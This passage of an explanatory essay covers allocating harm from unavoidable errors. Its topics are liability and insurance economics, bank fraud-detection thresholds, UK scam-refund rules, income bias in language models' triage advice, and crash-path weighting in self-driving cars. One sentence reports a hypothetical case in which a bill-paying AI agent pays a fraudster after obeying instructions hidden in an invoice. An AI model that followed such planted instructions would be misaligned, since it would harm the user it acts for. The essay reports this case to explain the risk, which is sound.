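Shavell applies similar reasoning to liability, starting with the case where nobody can buy insurance. Strict liability makes even careful injurers bear the risk, so it is more attractive than negligence when injurers are less risk-averse than victims, and less attractive when they are more risk-averse. If injurers are risk-averse, Shavell finds that damages under strict liability should be somewhat lower than the harm, because a small reduction from full damages relieves injurers of some risk and barely weakens their incentive to take care.

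But if both sides can buy insurance at a fair price, whichever side the law makes bear the loss can pass the risk to an insurer. Shavell concludes that differences in risk aversion then give essentially no reason to prefer one rule to the other.

But insurance is rarely sold at a fair price. Franzoni says running costs account for 30–40% of the premium in most markets, so people buy partial cover and bear the rest of the loss themselves. In his example, with cover priced 30% above the expected payout, the person facing a $50,000 loss would insure only $8,969 of it. When both sides buy some of this insurance, the efficient rule depends on the price of each side's cover and no longer on their wealth or dislike of risk.

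The cost of insurance can count against charging companies. In a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, Justice Roger Traynor of California argued that a manufacturer could insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. But Franzoni thinks it plausible that liability insurance costs more to run than victims' own insurance, since liability insurers also pay for investigations and lawyers. If so, efficient damages would cover only part of the loss, and victims would insure the rest more cheaply themselves. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, also warns that strict liability could greatly raise the cost of insuring the people it is meant to protect.

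Franzoni's result covers only losses that money can repair and gives no weight to redistribution. It is also of little help to a family that cannot find or afford insurance.

### The superior risk bearer

*Impossibility and Related Doctrines in Contract Law* (Posner and Rosenfield, 1977) develops a broader test for broken contracts. Suppose a factory orders a custom-built machine, and the maker's workshop burns down before delivery. A court has to decide whether the fire excuses the maker from paying damages. Under this test, the loss should fall on the *superior risk bearer*, the party that could have prevented the loss at reasonable cost or, failing that, insured against it more cheaply than the other party.

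To insure against a loss cheaply, a party has to estimate how likely the loss is and how large it would be, then pool the risk with others. It can pool the risk by buying a policy or, if it has enough similar risks, by insuring itself. A maker with one workshop may never have had a fire, whereas a manufacturer that buys from 200 workshops can expect one every so often and budget for it. The maker could therefore be the worse risk bearer even if it is rich. In the fraud example, the bank is much better placed to estimate and pool the loss because it sees millions of payments, while the shop sees only its own.

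The factors can also conflict. The machine's maker probably knows more about the chance of a fire, but the buyer knows how much a month without the machine would cost. Johnston (2025) reports in *An Economic Perspective on Contractual Excuse* that no judicial opinion has ever applied the test. American courts almost never excuse a party from a contract unless the contract provides for it, and they did the same in disputes over COVID-19 lockdowns.

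Businesses don't seem to want the test either. *The Impossibility Doctrine in Commercial Contracts* (Benoliel, 2020) examined 1,926 contracts that companies had disclosed to the US securities regulator and found that most did not adopt it. Benoliel had predicted this, because the test is expensive to apply and its results are uncertain. Johnston adds that under a strict rule, a party who wants to be excused has to bargain for it, which reveals the risk to the other side. These points count against letting a judge identify the superior risk bearer after the event. They are weaker evidence against using the idea in advance, when a bank and a software supplier are deciding who will pay for missed frauds.

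Courts may still need to know whether anyone could have insured a risk, and Abraham and Sharkey (2024) propose that judges in tort cases explicitly consider evidence on this. Asking whether a kind of risk is insurable is safer than asking whether a particular party holds a policy. If courts held whichever party was insured liable, some people would stop buying insurance to avoid liability.

### Losses that arrive together

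Pooling works well when losses are independent, meaning that one person's loss doesn't change the chance of another's. Suppose 10,000 bank customers each have an independent 1% chance of losing $10,000 in a year. An insurer covering them can expect about 100 claims, with a standard deviation of about 10. If it had enough money for 150 claims, it would almost never run short.

Now suppose that every loss would come from the same flaw in the bank's fraud model. The expected number of claims is still 100, but in 99 years out of 100 there are none, and in the other year there are 10,000, worth $100 million. Weaker links also matter. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two customers' losses, the standard deviation for $n$ customers with loss probability $p$ is

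$$\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr)}.$$

With a correlation of only 0.05, it rises from 10 claims to 223.

Insurers can pass large risks on to reinsurers, but Cutler and Zeckhauser describe how reinsurance markets run into difficulty as catastrophes grow. Even perfect sharing cannot remove a loss that makes the whole group poorer. In Borch's model, each party's final position depends only on the group's total loss. Aase (2022), in *Optimal Risk Sharing in Society*, calls this result the mutuality principle and relates it to pandemics.

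Correlation between losses can change who is best able to bear them. For modest risks, a party's risk premium is roughly the variance of its loss divided by twice its risk tolerance. A company that takes over $n$ independent risks from its customers faces $n$ times the variance of one customer's loss, so the total risk premium falls if the company is more risk-tolerant than a single customer. If the losses all happen together, the company faces $n^2$ times the variance, and the total premium falls only if the company is more than $n$ times as tolerant. With 10,000 customers who each have a risk tolerance of $50,000, the company would need a risk tolerance above $500 million. Below that, the risk is better left spread across the customers, who each bear one small loss.

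Franzoni reaches a similar conclusion in a separate paper on uncertain causes of harm. He finds that strict liability works better when harms are uncorrelated and victims dislike uncertainty at least as much as the injurer does. Negligence is preferable when harms are correlated and victims are numerous, as with design defects, and a fault in widely used software fits this second case. But many customers would have a risk tolerance far below $50,000, and some could not survive even one small loss.

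### Companies, and parties who cannot pay

A company has no wellbeing of its own, so its losses eventually reduce the wellbeing of its shareholders, workers or customers. Economists often treat large companies as indifferent to risk, and Arlen accepts this for many but not all. The assumption makes most sense when shareholders own small stakes in many businesses.

With logarithmic utility, a $1 million loss divided among 100,000 shareholders with $100,000 each would reduce their total utility by about 10 units. If the company instead dismissed 50 workers, and each lost $20,000 out of $40,000, the reduction would be about 35 units. The company's accounts could show the same $1 million loss either way. Higher prices would spread the loss among customers. A measure based on the company's size can therefore overstate how well a loss can be absorbed when it falls on vulnerable people.

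Lawyers call a party *judgment-proof* if it has too little money to pay a judgment. A $100,000 judgment would hardly change that party's welfare, so a careless measure could rank it as very able to absorb the loss, even though the loss would stay with the victim.

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) shows that an injurer's inability to pay in full also weakens prevention. An injurer with $30,000 treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability like one that creates a $30,000 liability, because he would lose $30,000 either way. If he bought full insurance, 70% of the premium would cover the $70,000 that he would never have paid, so he may reasonably buy none, even if he dislikes risk.

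The effect of limited assets on care depends on the liability rule. Suppose the firm in the earlier example, which can spend £30 to reduce its chance of doing £1,000 of harm from 10% to 6%, has only £500 to lose. Under strict liability, taking no care costs it £50 on average, whereas taking care costs £30 plus an expected payment of £30, so it takes no care. Under negligence, spending the £30 removes its liability, so it takes care. If its assets were very small, it would take no care under either rule.

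A government can require people to hold minimum assets or liability insurance before they do something risky. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that both requirements can improve decisions but may exclude people with few assets from worthwhile activities. Compulsory insurance tends to increase care if the insurer can observe how careful its customers are, and tends to reduce it otherwise.

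### Why money does not absorb an injury

All these measures concern money, which can replace a phone but can't undo a spinal injury. Suppose a person's utility is $\ln W + h$ while healthy and $\ln W$ after a spinal injury, where $h$ is the value of health. Suppose also that $h$ is 5 for everyone and that the injury brings a $10,000 hospital bill.

An uninsured person with $20,000 loses 5.693 units, and an uninsured millionaire loses 5.010. The bill alone hurts the poorer person 69 times as much as the millionaire, but the injury and the bill together hurt her only 14% more. If an insurer pays the bill, each still loses 5 units from the injury itself.

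Measuring the injury in dollars makes matters worse, because a program that minimised the dollar figure would injure the poorer person even though the injury harms both people equally, by 5 units. Leaving the bill aside, each would give up just over 99% of their wealth to avoid the injury, which is about $19,900 for one and $993,000 for the other. How well someone can live with an injury depends on their age, their general health and whether they work at a desk or on a building site, and insurance doesn't change any of these.

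## Sending a model's mistakes to people who can bear them

Wherever a bank sets the threshold of its fraud model, it will block some honest payments and let some frauds through. But the bank can influence who suffers these errors by using different thresholds for different customers.

### When to block a payment

Let $p$ be the probability that a payment is fraudulent. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of blocking an honest payment (a *false positive*) and $C_{FN}$ the cost of missing a fraud (a *false negative*). Blocking does harm only if the payment is honest, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Letting the payment through has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. The bank should therefore block when $p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP}$, which rearranges to

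$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}.$$

The threshold is 50% if a missed fraud and a wrong block are equally bad, and 1% if a missed fraud is 99 times worse.

The formula assumes that correct decisions cost nothing and that the scores are true probabilities, so that one in twenty payments scored at 5% is fraudulent. Real scores are often inaccurate. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) applied the same formula to software that flags malicious edits, and a threshold chosen by trial and error on test data had a lower total cost than the one the formula gave.

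Costs also differ between payments. In *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020), a missed fraud costs the amount of the transfer, and every block costs the bank the same fixed sum, whether or not the transfer was fraudulent. If that sum is £10, the bank should block a £50 transfer only when the probability of fraud is above 20%, but a £1,000 transfer when it is above 1%. The paper suggests that a bank could replace the fixed cost of a wrong block with one that reflects how much trouble the block causes the customer. This small change to the code would let the bank take account of who can absorb a mistake.

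### A rich customer and a poor one

Suppose a missed fraud does 1,000 units of harm, which falls on the bank because it refunds the customer. Wrongly blocking a payment does 200 units of harm to a poor customer, whose rent is late and who has no other account, and 10 to a rich customer, who pays with another card. Putting these harms in a common unit requires the comparisons between people that Posner distrusted. The threshold for blocking a payment is a fraud probability of 200/1,200, or 16.7%, for the poor customer and 10/1,010, or 1.0%, for the rich one.

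Suppose each group makes 1,000 suspicious payments, of which 900 have a 3% chance of being fraud and 100 have a 12% chance. A bank that treated everyone alike might use the average cost of a wrong block, 105, which gives a threshold of 9.5%.

| | One threshold (9.5%) | Separate thresholds (16.7% and 1.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong blocks, poor customers | 88 | 0 |
| Wrong blocks, rich customers | 88 | 961 |
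| Missed frauds, poor customers | 27 | 39 |
| Missed frauds, rich customers | 27 | 0 |
| Total harm | 72,480 | 48,610 |

Separate thresholds cut total harm by a third. They also raise wrong blocks from 176 to 961, all of them on rich customers. This is harm steering, although each block does little harm. Poor customers suffer 12 more frauds, which is tolerable only if the bank refunds them.

If the poor customer had to bear a fraud alone, it might hurt her as much as a cost of 3,000. Her threshold would then fall to 200/3,200, or 6.3%. Although the probabilities haven't changed, the bank should then block her group's payments with a 12% chance of fraud, which would stop honest payments from 88 poor customers. A refund allocates a loss, but it also changes which customers the model should steer harm towards, so a bank needs to know who will pay for missed frauds before it can choose good thresholds.

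### How refunds work in Britain

Britain has something close to the version with refunds. Under the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) rules of October 2024, the sending and receiving banks each pay half the refund when a customer falls for authorised push payment fraud. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, describes the exceptions. A bank may deduct up to £100 from a claim, need not refund more than £85,000, and can refuse a customer who took too little care, for example by ignoring warnings. The rules don't cover payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges.

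The customer's wealth doesn't matter under these rules. The nearest thing to a test of whether a customer can absorb the loss is an exception for vulnerable customers, whom banks can't refuse to reimburse for lack of care or charge the £100. But the exception covers only people whose circumstances made it harder to protect themselves from the scam, so a poor customer who was alert doesn't qualify, even if the loss would ruin her. The regulator did consider what payment firms could absorb. The PSR's *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024) defended the £85,000 cap partly as a way to limit the firms' financial risk.

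Frontier Economics found that the value of these scams was about 21% lower in the first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of all scam losses that banks refunded rose from 54% to 65%. For losses that the rules cover, the share was still 88% after 18 months (PSR, 2026). Refund rates ranged from 21% to 94% across firms, partly because firms keep records differently. Two equally poor customers could therefore need different thresholds if they use different banks.

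A refund doesn't undo all the harm, either. In a survey that Frontier Economics cites, 85% of victims reported long-term effects from the scam. $C_{FN}$ should include this distress even when the bank refunds every pound.

Moral hazard doesn't seem to have been a serious problem so far. Banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, and the PSR sees no sign that customers have become much less cautious. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the rules existed, and people who don't know about refunds are unlikely to become careless because of them.

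The rules may also have made wrong blocks more common. On a £1,000 scam, the sending bank now loses £500. Suppose a wrong block costs that bank only £5 in staff time. The bank then minimises its costs by setting the threshold at 5/505, or about 1%, for rich and poor customers alike, although the right threshold for the poor customer was 16.7%. It has little reason to consider her rent. Frontier Economics found that stronger controls had added friction to some payments, mainly higher-risk ones but potentially also those of vulnerable customers, though it found little evidence of wider harm. Making banks compensate customers for wrong blocks would give banks a reason to raise the threshold.

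Some fraud seems to have moved to payments that the rules don't cover. Losses on international scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics puts the net benefit of the policy at £17–29 million a year. If the policy caused the whole rise in international scams, the estimate falls to between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain, even with an allowance for prevented scams that don't yet show up in the data.

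Business Quarter's more recent *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that losses from authorised push payment fraud reached £316 million in the first half of 2026, up 22% on a year earlier. That total includes payments outside the refund rules, and some of the scams are older because claims are counted when banks close them, but it still suggests that the first year's fall may not last.

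The refund rules were still in force in early December 2026. The PSR (2026) planned to consult on changes that month, including clearer guidance on how careful customers must be, and to announce its decision in May 2027. The rules leave a gap around AI agents that pay bills for their users. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, from the London think tank RUSI, describes a hypothetical small business whose agent pays a fraudster because of instructions hidden in an invoice. The rules define a scam as the deception of a consumer but don't make clear whether deceiving the consumer's software counts.

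### What the bank would have to know

To estimate the harm of wrongly blocking a payment today, a bank would have to know whether the customer's rent is due and whether the customer has savings elsewhere, a second card, or children who depend on the account. Estimating the harm of a missed fraud would require knowing whether anyone would refund the loss and what the customer would have left if nobody did.

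Banks mostly see balances, which are a poor guide to how well a customer can bear a loss. A pensioner with a valuable house may keep £100 in her current account. A self-employed plumber may have £30,000 in his, most of which he owes in tax. Even a trained person with the customer's file can struggle to judge their circumstances. Under the British refund rules, the share of claimants classed as vulnerable ranged from 2% to 38% across firms.

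Mistakes about customers' wealth can wipe out the benefit of separate thresholds. Suppose one in five of the customers whom the bank treats as rich is actually poor. A wrong block in that group then does 48 of harm on average instead of 10, and the right threshold is 4.6% instead of 1.0%. If the bank keeps using 1.0%, it blocks the 900 payments with a 3% chance of fraud. That prevents 27 frauds, which would have done 27,000 of harm, but causes 873 wrong blocks, which do about 41,900, so the bank would do better to let those payments through.

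A proxy can also be systematically wrong. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes how a choice of proxy can build existing inequality into a prediction. The best-known case is an American algorithm that used patients' expected medical costs as a proxy for their medical needs. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much help Black patients needed. Using insurance spending to measure how well someone can absorb a loss has the same flaw, because people who can't afford cover and people who don't need it both spend nothing.

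People would also respond to the thresholds. A rich customer who is tired of blocked payments could move his savings to another bank so that he looks poor. Fraudsters have a stronger motive to adapt. If a bank lets through poor customers' payments with up to a 16.7% chance of fraud, criminals will learn to target poor customers, and the model will underestimate those customers' risk until the bank retrains it. The bank may refund the money, but the people the policy was meant to spare would be scammed more often.

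### Data protection and discrimination law

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a bank needs a lawful basis and a specific purpose for using personal data, and may use only the data that the purpose requires. Income and savings are ordinary personal data, so a bank that meets these conditions can use them. Health data have much stronger protection, which makes it harder for the bank to consider that a customer pays a carer from the account.

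The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Blocking a rent payment could well qualify. The bank would then need the customer's explicit consent, a law that authorises the decision, or a contract that makes it necessary. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sold banks a score for how well each customer can absorb a loss. Britain inherited these rules, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the restriction for decisions that don't use sensitive data.

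American law is looser about what a bank does with its own records. The main federal statute on financial privacy, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, deals more with sharing customers' data outside the company than with using it inside.

Discrimination law mostly doesn't cover wealth. Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects nine characteristics, including race, sex, age and disability, but not income. The EU's equality directives leave it out too, although French law forbids discrimination against people because their economic situation makes them vulnerable. In the United States, the Supreme Court declined in 1973 to treat poverty as a specially protected category under the Constitution. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating against people who receive public assistance, but it covers credit, not ordinary transfers.

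But wealth correlates with characteristics that the law does protect. Older people have more savings on average, so a bank that blocks rich customers more often will also block older customers more often. British and EU law can treat such a rule as indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. British law gives financial services a wide exemption for age, but not for race.

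The very low threshold for rich customers might not be legal. British banks can hold a suspicious payment for up to four working days, but only if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, and a 1% chance may not be enough. Leniency towards poor customers is easier to defend, because guidance from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority treats a low ability to withstand financial shocks as a form of vulnerability that firms should pay attention to.

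### What language models do with a person's income

A company could describe a customer's circumstances to a language model instead of using the formula. Most of the evidence on what would happen comes from medicine, where researchers change a patient's social description but keep the symptoms the same.

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on 500 emergency cases. Each case appeared once without social information and 23 more times with a label such as "high-income" or "unhoused". The models judged how urgent the case was, which tests the patient needed, where to treat them and whether to assess their mental health. The final paper, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, covered 1,000 cases, with 32 versions of each, and analyzed more than 1.7 million outputs. The models recommended advanced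 imaging, such as CT scans, significantly more often for high-income patients than for low- and middle-income patients with the same symptoms.

If the harm is a missed diagnosis, these models shifted it towards poorer patients. But in the 2024 version, some models were more likely to recommend admitting homeless patients to hospital, so the direction of the shift depended on what the models were asked. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* and found no improvement over the older GPT-4o.

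Other tests found models favouring people with less. *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* (Gandhi and Balas, 2026) had GPT-5 choose between two patients 30,618 times, in seven scenarios such as a fast-track appointment or a place on a home monitoring programme. The instructions stated that both patients had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit. GPT-5 chose a patient with a high-status job over an otherwise identical service worker 30.5% of the time, when no preference would have given 50%. Being a major donor to the hospital reduced a patient's chances by 18 percentage points. The study tested status, not income, and the choices were unreliable. GPT-5 picked whichever patient came first in the prompt 76.6% of the time, so the order mattered more than the patient's job.

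Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same account of a two-week headache with blurred vision, changing one sentence about the patient. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent 23% of patients from "one of the nicest postcodes" to the emergency room, and 73% of those in public housing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 63% of patients with private insurance and all of the uninsured. GPT-5.4-mini sent nearly everyone. The study ran only 30 trials for each description and used a single set of symptoms.

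Gemini rated the symptoms as equally severe for every patient and changed only its advice. The threshold formula would produce the same pattern if it used the same probability for every patient but different cutoffs. A patient without a regular doctor has more to lose if nobody catches a dangerous illness today, which supports a lower threshold for sending her to hospital, but an unnecessary emergency visit is also a greater burden on her. Wong's strongest objection is that these symptoms need urgent attention in anyone, so the model put richer patients at risk by telling them to wait.

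Gemini's decisions also varied when the only clue to a patient's finances was an American ZIP code. It sent 75.1% of patients from poor areas to the emergency room and 63.7% of those from rich areas. Telling the model to ignore where patients lived cut the gap from 11.4 points to 5.8. Comparing decisions across ZIP codes exposed the effect, which reading the explanations alone would have missed because none of the 2,100 mentioned income or location. The results also suggest that patients who want to be seen quickly could easily game such a system by claiming to be uninsured.

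A model that considers what people can afford may offer poorer people less. *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction* found that, in a simulated insurance review, a model recommended a skin graft to poorer patients because it would mean less time off work, and a more complex tissue transfer to richer patients because they could manage the aftercare. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) tested four models as tutors and found that all of them wrote more complex explanations for students from high-income families. So a company that wants its system to protect people who can't absorb a loss can't rely on simply telling it their income.

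### Putting welfare weights into the model

A more deliberate approach is to write the priorities into the objective that the model optimises. Economists often describe the good of a group as a weighted sum of its members' wellbeing,

$$W = w_1 u_1 + w_2 u_2 + \dots + w_n u_n,$$

where $u_i$ is person $i$'s wellbeing and $w_i$ is how much it counts. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) points out that a model trained for average accuracy already takes a position on distribution, because it counts every error equally.

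*Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) works backwards from a model's decisions to the weights that would make those decisions the best available. In the bank example, the single threshold of 9.5% makes sense only if a wrong block counts as 105 units of harm for either customer. The actual harm was 200 for the poor customer and 10 for the rich one, so the implied weights are 0.525 for the poor customer and 10.5 for the rich one. This seemingly neutral threshold is therefore the best choice only for someone who cares 20 times as much about a unit of harm to the rich customer. *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification* (2018) makes a similar point about loans. If a loan does more good for a poor applicant than for a rich one with the same credit score, a lender that ranks them equally must be giving the poor applicant's wellbeing less weight.

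Equal weights already produce the separate thresholds of 16.7% and 1.0%, because the costs reflect how much each mistake hurts. Someone who thinks that harm to badly off people matters more in itself could also double the poor customer's weight. Wrongly blocking her would then count as 400, and her threshold would rise to 400/1,400, or 28.6%. It rises only because the bank pays for the missed fraud. If she bore the fraud herself, doubling her weight would double both costs and leave her threshold at 6.3%.

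The most extreme version gives weight only to the worst-off group. If the bank refunds every penny and poor customers' only remaining harm is from wrong blocks, the bank should never block their payments, which fraudsters would quickly notice. Milder weights avoid this result, but somebody still has to choose them. Welfare economists usually assign the job to a "social planner", a real or imaginary body that represents society's preferences. A bank's fraud team has no such mandate, and a change in the weights could move thousands of blocked payments from one group of customers to another. Written weights at least give a regulator or a customer a specific number to dispute, unlike the hidden effect of a ZIP code.

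## Whom a self-driving car hits when a crash cannot be avoided

Directing unavoidable harm to those best able to absorb it matters far more when a self-driving car is about to crash than when a bank blocks a payment, because a crash can cause injuries, such as a broken spine, that no refund can undo.

In 2016 Christoph von Hugo, an executive at Mercedes-Benz, suggested that the company's future self-driving cars would save the people inside even if pedestrians died. Casey (2017), in *Amoral Machines*, recounts that after an outcry the company said he had been misquoted, and that its parent, Daimler, denied that programmers or machines had any right to weigh the value of human lives. But a moving car has to take some path, and the path it takes affects who is at risk.

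### How a planner scores a path

The planning software in a self-driving car repeatedly generates possible paths for the next few seconds, scores them and follows the best one. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a well-known attempt at the Technical University of Munich to build ethics into the scores. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2023.

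For each path, the Munich planner predicts where other road users are likely to go and calculates the probability $p$ of hitting each of them. It also estimates the harm $H$ that a collision would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The risk to each person is the expected harm, $pH$.

The harm depends mostly on how much the crash changes a vehicle's speed. If vehicles A and B meet at a relative speed of $v$, the change for A is

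$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}\,v,$$

where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are their masses. A second formula turns the change in speed into harm:

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v - c_{\text{area}}}}.$$

The constants come from American crash records, and $c_{\text{area}}$ depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. The result is roughly the chance of a serious injury. A separate version of the formula covers pedestrians and cyclists.

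Suppose a self-driving car weighing 1,500 kg must hit either a 2,500 kg SUV or a 1,000 kg hatchback at a relative speed of 60 km/h, with one person in each vehicle. With made-up constants ($c_0 = 5$, $c_1 = 0.1$ and no effect of impact area), the formulas give these results:

| | Change in speed, struck vehicle | Change in speed, self-driving car | Serious injury, struck vehicle | Serious injury, self-driving car | Expected serious injuries |
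|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the SUV | 22.5 km/h | 37.5 km/h | 6.0% | 22.3% | 0.283 |
| Hit the hatchback | 36 km/h | 24 km/h | 19.8% | 6.9% | 0.267 |

On these figures, hitting the SUV is slightly worse overall. The two changes in speed always add up to 60 km/h, so extra mass protects a vehicle's occupants by shifting more of the change to the other vehicle. Aiming for the heavier vehicle here mostly moves the danger from a stranger to the self-driving car's own passenger.

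The formulas leave out the hatchback's age, though. If its weak frame raised its driver's risk by half, to 29.7%, hitting the SUV would be the better choice.

The planner then combines the risks by adding up several penalties. One is the average risk to everyone involved, and another is the average difference in risk between people. These two can conflict. If one path gives a cyclist and a passenger a 2% risk each, and another gives the cyclist 3% and the passenger none, the second path has the lower average but the first is more equal. A third penalty depends on the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The planner also gives less weight to the risk to someone responsible for the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

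Finally, the planner has a maximum acceptable risk. It may take a path that exceeds this limit only if it has no better option. If overtaking a cyclist would be too risky, for example, the car stays behind.

### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that didn't consider risk.

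The comparison focused on the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, because most risks were close to zero. The car's own risks were similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical planner led to clearly lower risks for other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

The simulated crashes were less conclusive. Pedestrians and cyclists suffered about the same total harm under both planners, perhaps because there were few crashes to compare. The other road users didn't react to the car, so the researchers left responsibility out of the test. They gave the remaining principles equal weight as an example, but thought society should choose the real weights. The university (TUM, 2023) said it would next test the planner on the road in its research vehicle, EDGAR.

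In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner's use of established ethical principles. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), they objected that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. The cyclist and the passenger above show how principles can conflict. When they do, the outcome depends on the weights, which the principles don't determine.

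Li and Okhrin (2025) later built on the Munich risk formula in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, using it to train a driving system by trial and error on recorded traffic. The system learns to drive well while keeping the total risk to all road users low, and it revisits rare, dangerous moments more often to learn from them. Li and Okhrin report that it reduced risk compared with other methods without driving worse. However, the weight it gives each person is hidden inside the trained model.

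*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) makes the weights explicit. It scores possible paths by how well they fit the reasons of the people affected, such as obeying the law or saving time, and includes a term that discourages ignoring anyone completely.

To study how much risk a car should take on for the sake of others, Tolksdorf and colleagues tested three settings in 683 simulated scenarios. A selfish setting minimised only the car's own risk, an altruistic setting minimised only other people's, and a balanced setting minimised the average of the two. Compared with the selfish setting, the balanced setting raised the car's own risk by 7.5–8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4–22.3%. The altruistic setting had the highest total risk because it put the car in much more danger than the balanced setting did, without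 consistently making others much safer. The other road users in the simulations again didn't react, and the researchers chose by hand how well those road users could predict the car's movements.

They also criticise the Munich planner for assuming that both sides of a possible collision face the same risk. This is only partly fair, because the planner's harm formula does assign greater harm to the lighter vehicle. But they are right that uncertainty can differ too. A self-driving car may have exact data on its own path while a driver with the car in her blind spot has no idea where it is going.

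### Adding a weight for ability to absorb

It would be easy to add ability to absorb to such a planner. Each person $i$ would get a weight $a_i$, lower for those who can better absorb a loss, and the planner would minimise

$$\sum_i a_i\, p_i H_i.$$

The Munich planner already discounts the risk of people who are responsible for a danger, so the programming would hardly change.

Weighting injuries by wealth could have a large effect. Suppose a car must swerve either left, with a 12% chance of seriously injuring a poor pedestrian, or right, with a 16% chance of seriously injuring a rich one. A planner that counts both injuries equally goes left. If it counts the rich pedestrian's injury half as much, her 16% risk is treated as 8%, and the car goes right. In every 100 such events, 16 people would be seriously injured on average instead of 12.

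Physical robustness doesn't need an extra weight, because it already affects the estimate of harm, $H$. If a helmet or a strong frame makes an injury less likely, $H$ should be lower. The weight would therefore mainly represent wealth and insurance, which don't prevent physical injury.

Weighting injuries by the victim's wealth would be of little use even to someone who wants to minimise the total loss of wellbeing. In the earlier example of a spinal injury with a hospital bill, the uninsured poorer person's total loss was only 14% greater than the uninsured millionaire's, which would justify a weight of 0.88 for the millionaire. That weight would change the car's path only if her risk exceeded the poorer person's by less than 14%, and a planner that estimates injuries from mass and speed is unlikely to be that accurate. If an insurer pays the hospital bill, both people lose the same amount,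 so the weight should be 1. Paying the poorer victim's bill after the crash would also remove the financial difference, without making the car more likely to hit the millionaire.

### Penalising people for protecting themselves

The philosopher Patrick Lin imagines a self-driving car that must hit either a motorcyclist wearing a helmet, who would probably survive, or one without a helmet, who probably wouldn't. A planner that minimises harm hits the rider with the helmet, so wearing it puts him at greater risk in this situation.

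Lin writes that a self-driving car designed to protect other people might hit a Volvo SUV rather than a small car with a poor safety record. A car designed to protect its own passengers would instead hit the lightest vehicle available. He argues that the software resembles a targeting system in either case. If it targets safe cars, their owners suffer because they cared about safety or needed room for a large family. He worries that fewer people would buy safe cars, and that some motorcyclists would stop wearing helmets.

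A helmet is a clearer case than a heavy SUV because it protects the rider without endangering anyone else. Extra mass makes a collision worse for the other vehicle, so a rule that discouraged heavy vehicles might do some good, but one that discouraged helmets would not.

One reply is that such choices are too rare to affect what people wear. This seems right for a well-informed rider, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that each year 1 rider in 1,000 has a serious crash, and that a helmet cuts the chance of dying in it from 10% to 6%. Helmets then save 40 lives a year per million riders. Suppose also that once a year, for every million riders, a self-driving car has to choose which of two motorcyclists to hit. If both wear helmets, each has a 50% chance of being hit and a 3% chance of dying. Either would be spared if he alone had no helmet. Because each choice involves two riders,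 the average rider's extra risk from wearing a helmet is 0.06 in a million a year, less than 1/600 of the helmet's benefit.

However, people don't always respond to the real size of a risk. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) reviews decades of research that found people worry more about dangers that are vivid, unfamiliar and imposed on them. A headline about self-driving cars that aim for people wearing helmets could influence people more than the statistics.

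A planner that weighs risks also does so throughout ordinary driving. If it predicts less harm to a rider with a helmet, it may leave that rider less room whenever it passes, which happens much more often than an unavoidable crash. If this gave riders with helmets 10% more serious crashes, their deaths would rise from 60 to 66 per million, and the helmet would lose 15% of its benefit.

Because forced choices are rare, targeting riders with helmets would also save few lives. If a car must hit either a rider with a helmet or one without, always hitting the rider with the helmet gives a 6% chance of death, and choosing at random gives 8%. With one such choice a year per million riders, targeting would save one life every 50 years. It seems better to give up that benefit and calculate the harm as if every motorcyclist wore the same equipment. Riders with helmets would then get the full benefit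 of their precaution, because wearing a helmet would not make the car more likely to hit them.

Aiming for the better-insured owner would also penalise precaution, and insurance, unlike a helmet, would not soften the impact.

### Scratched cars and a broken spine

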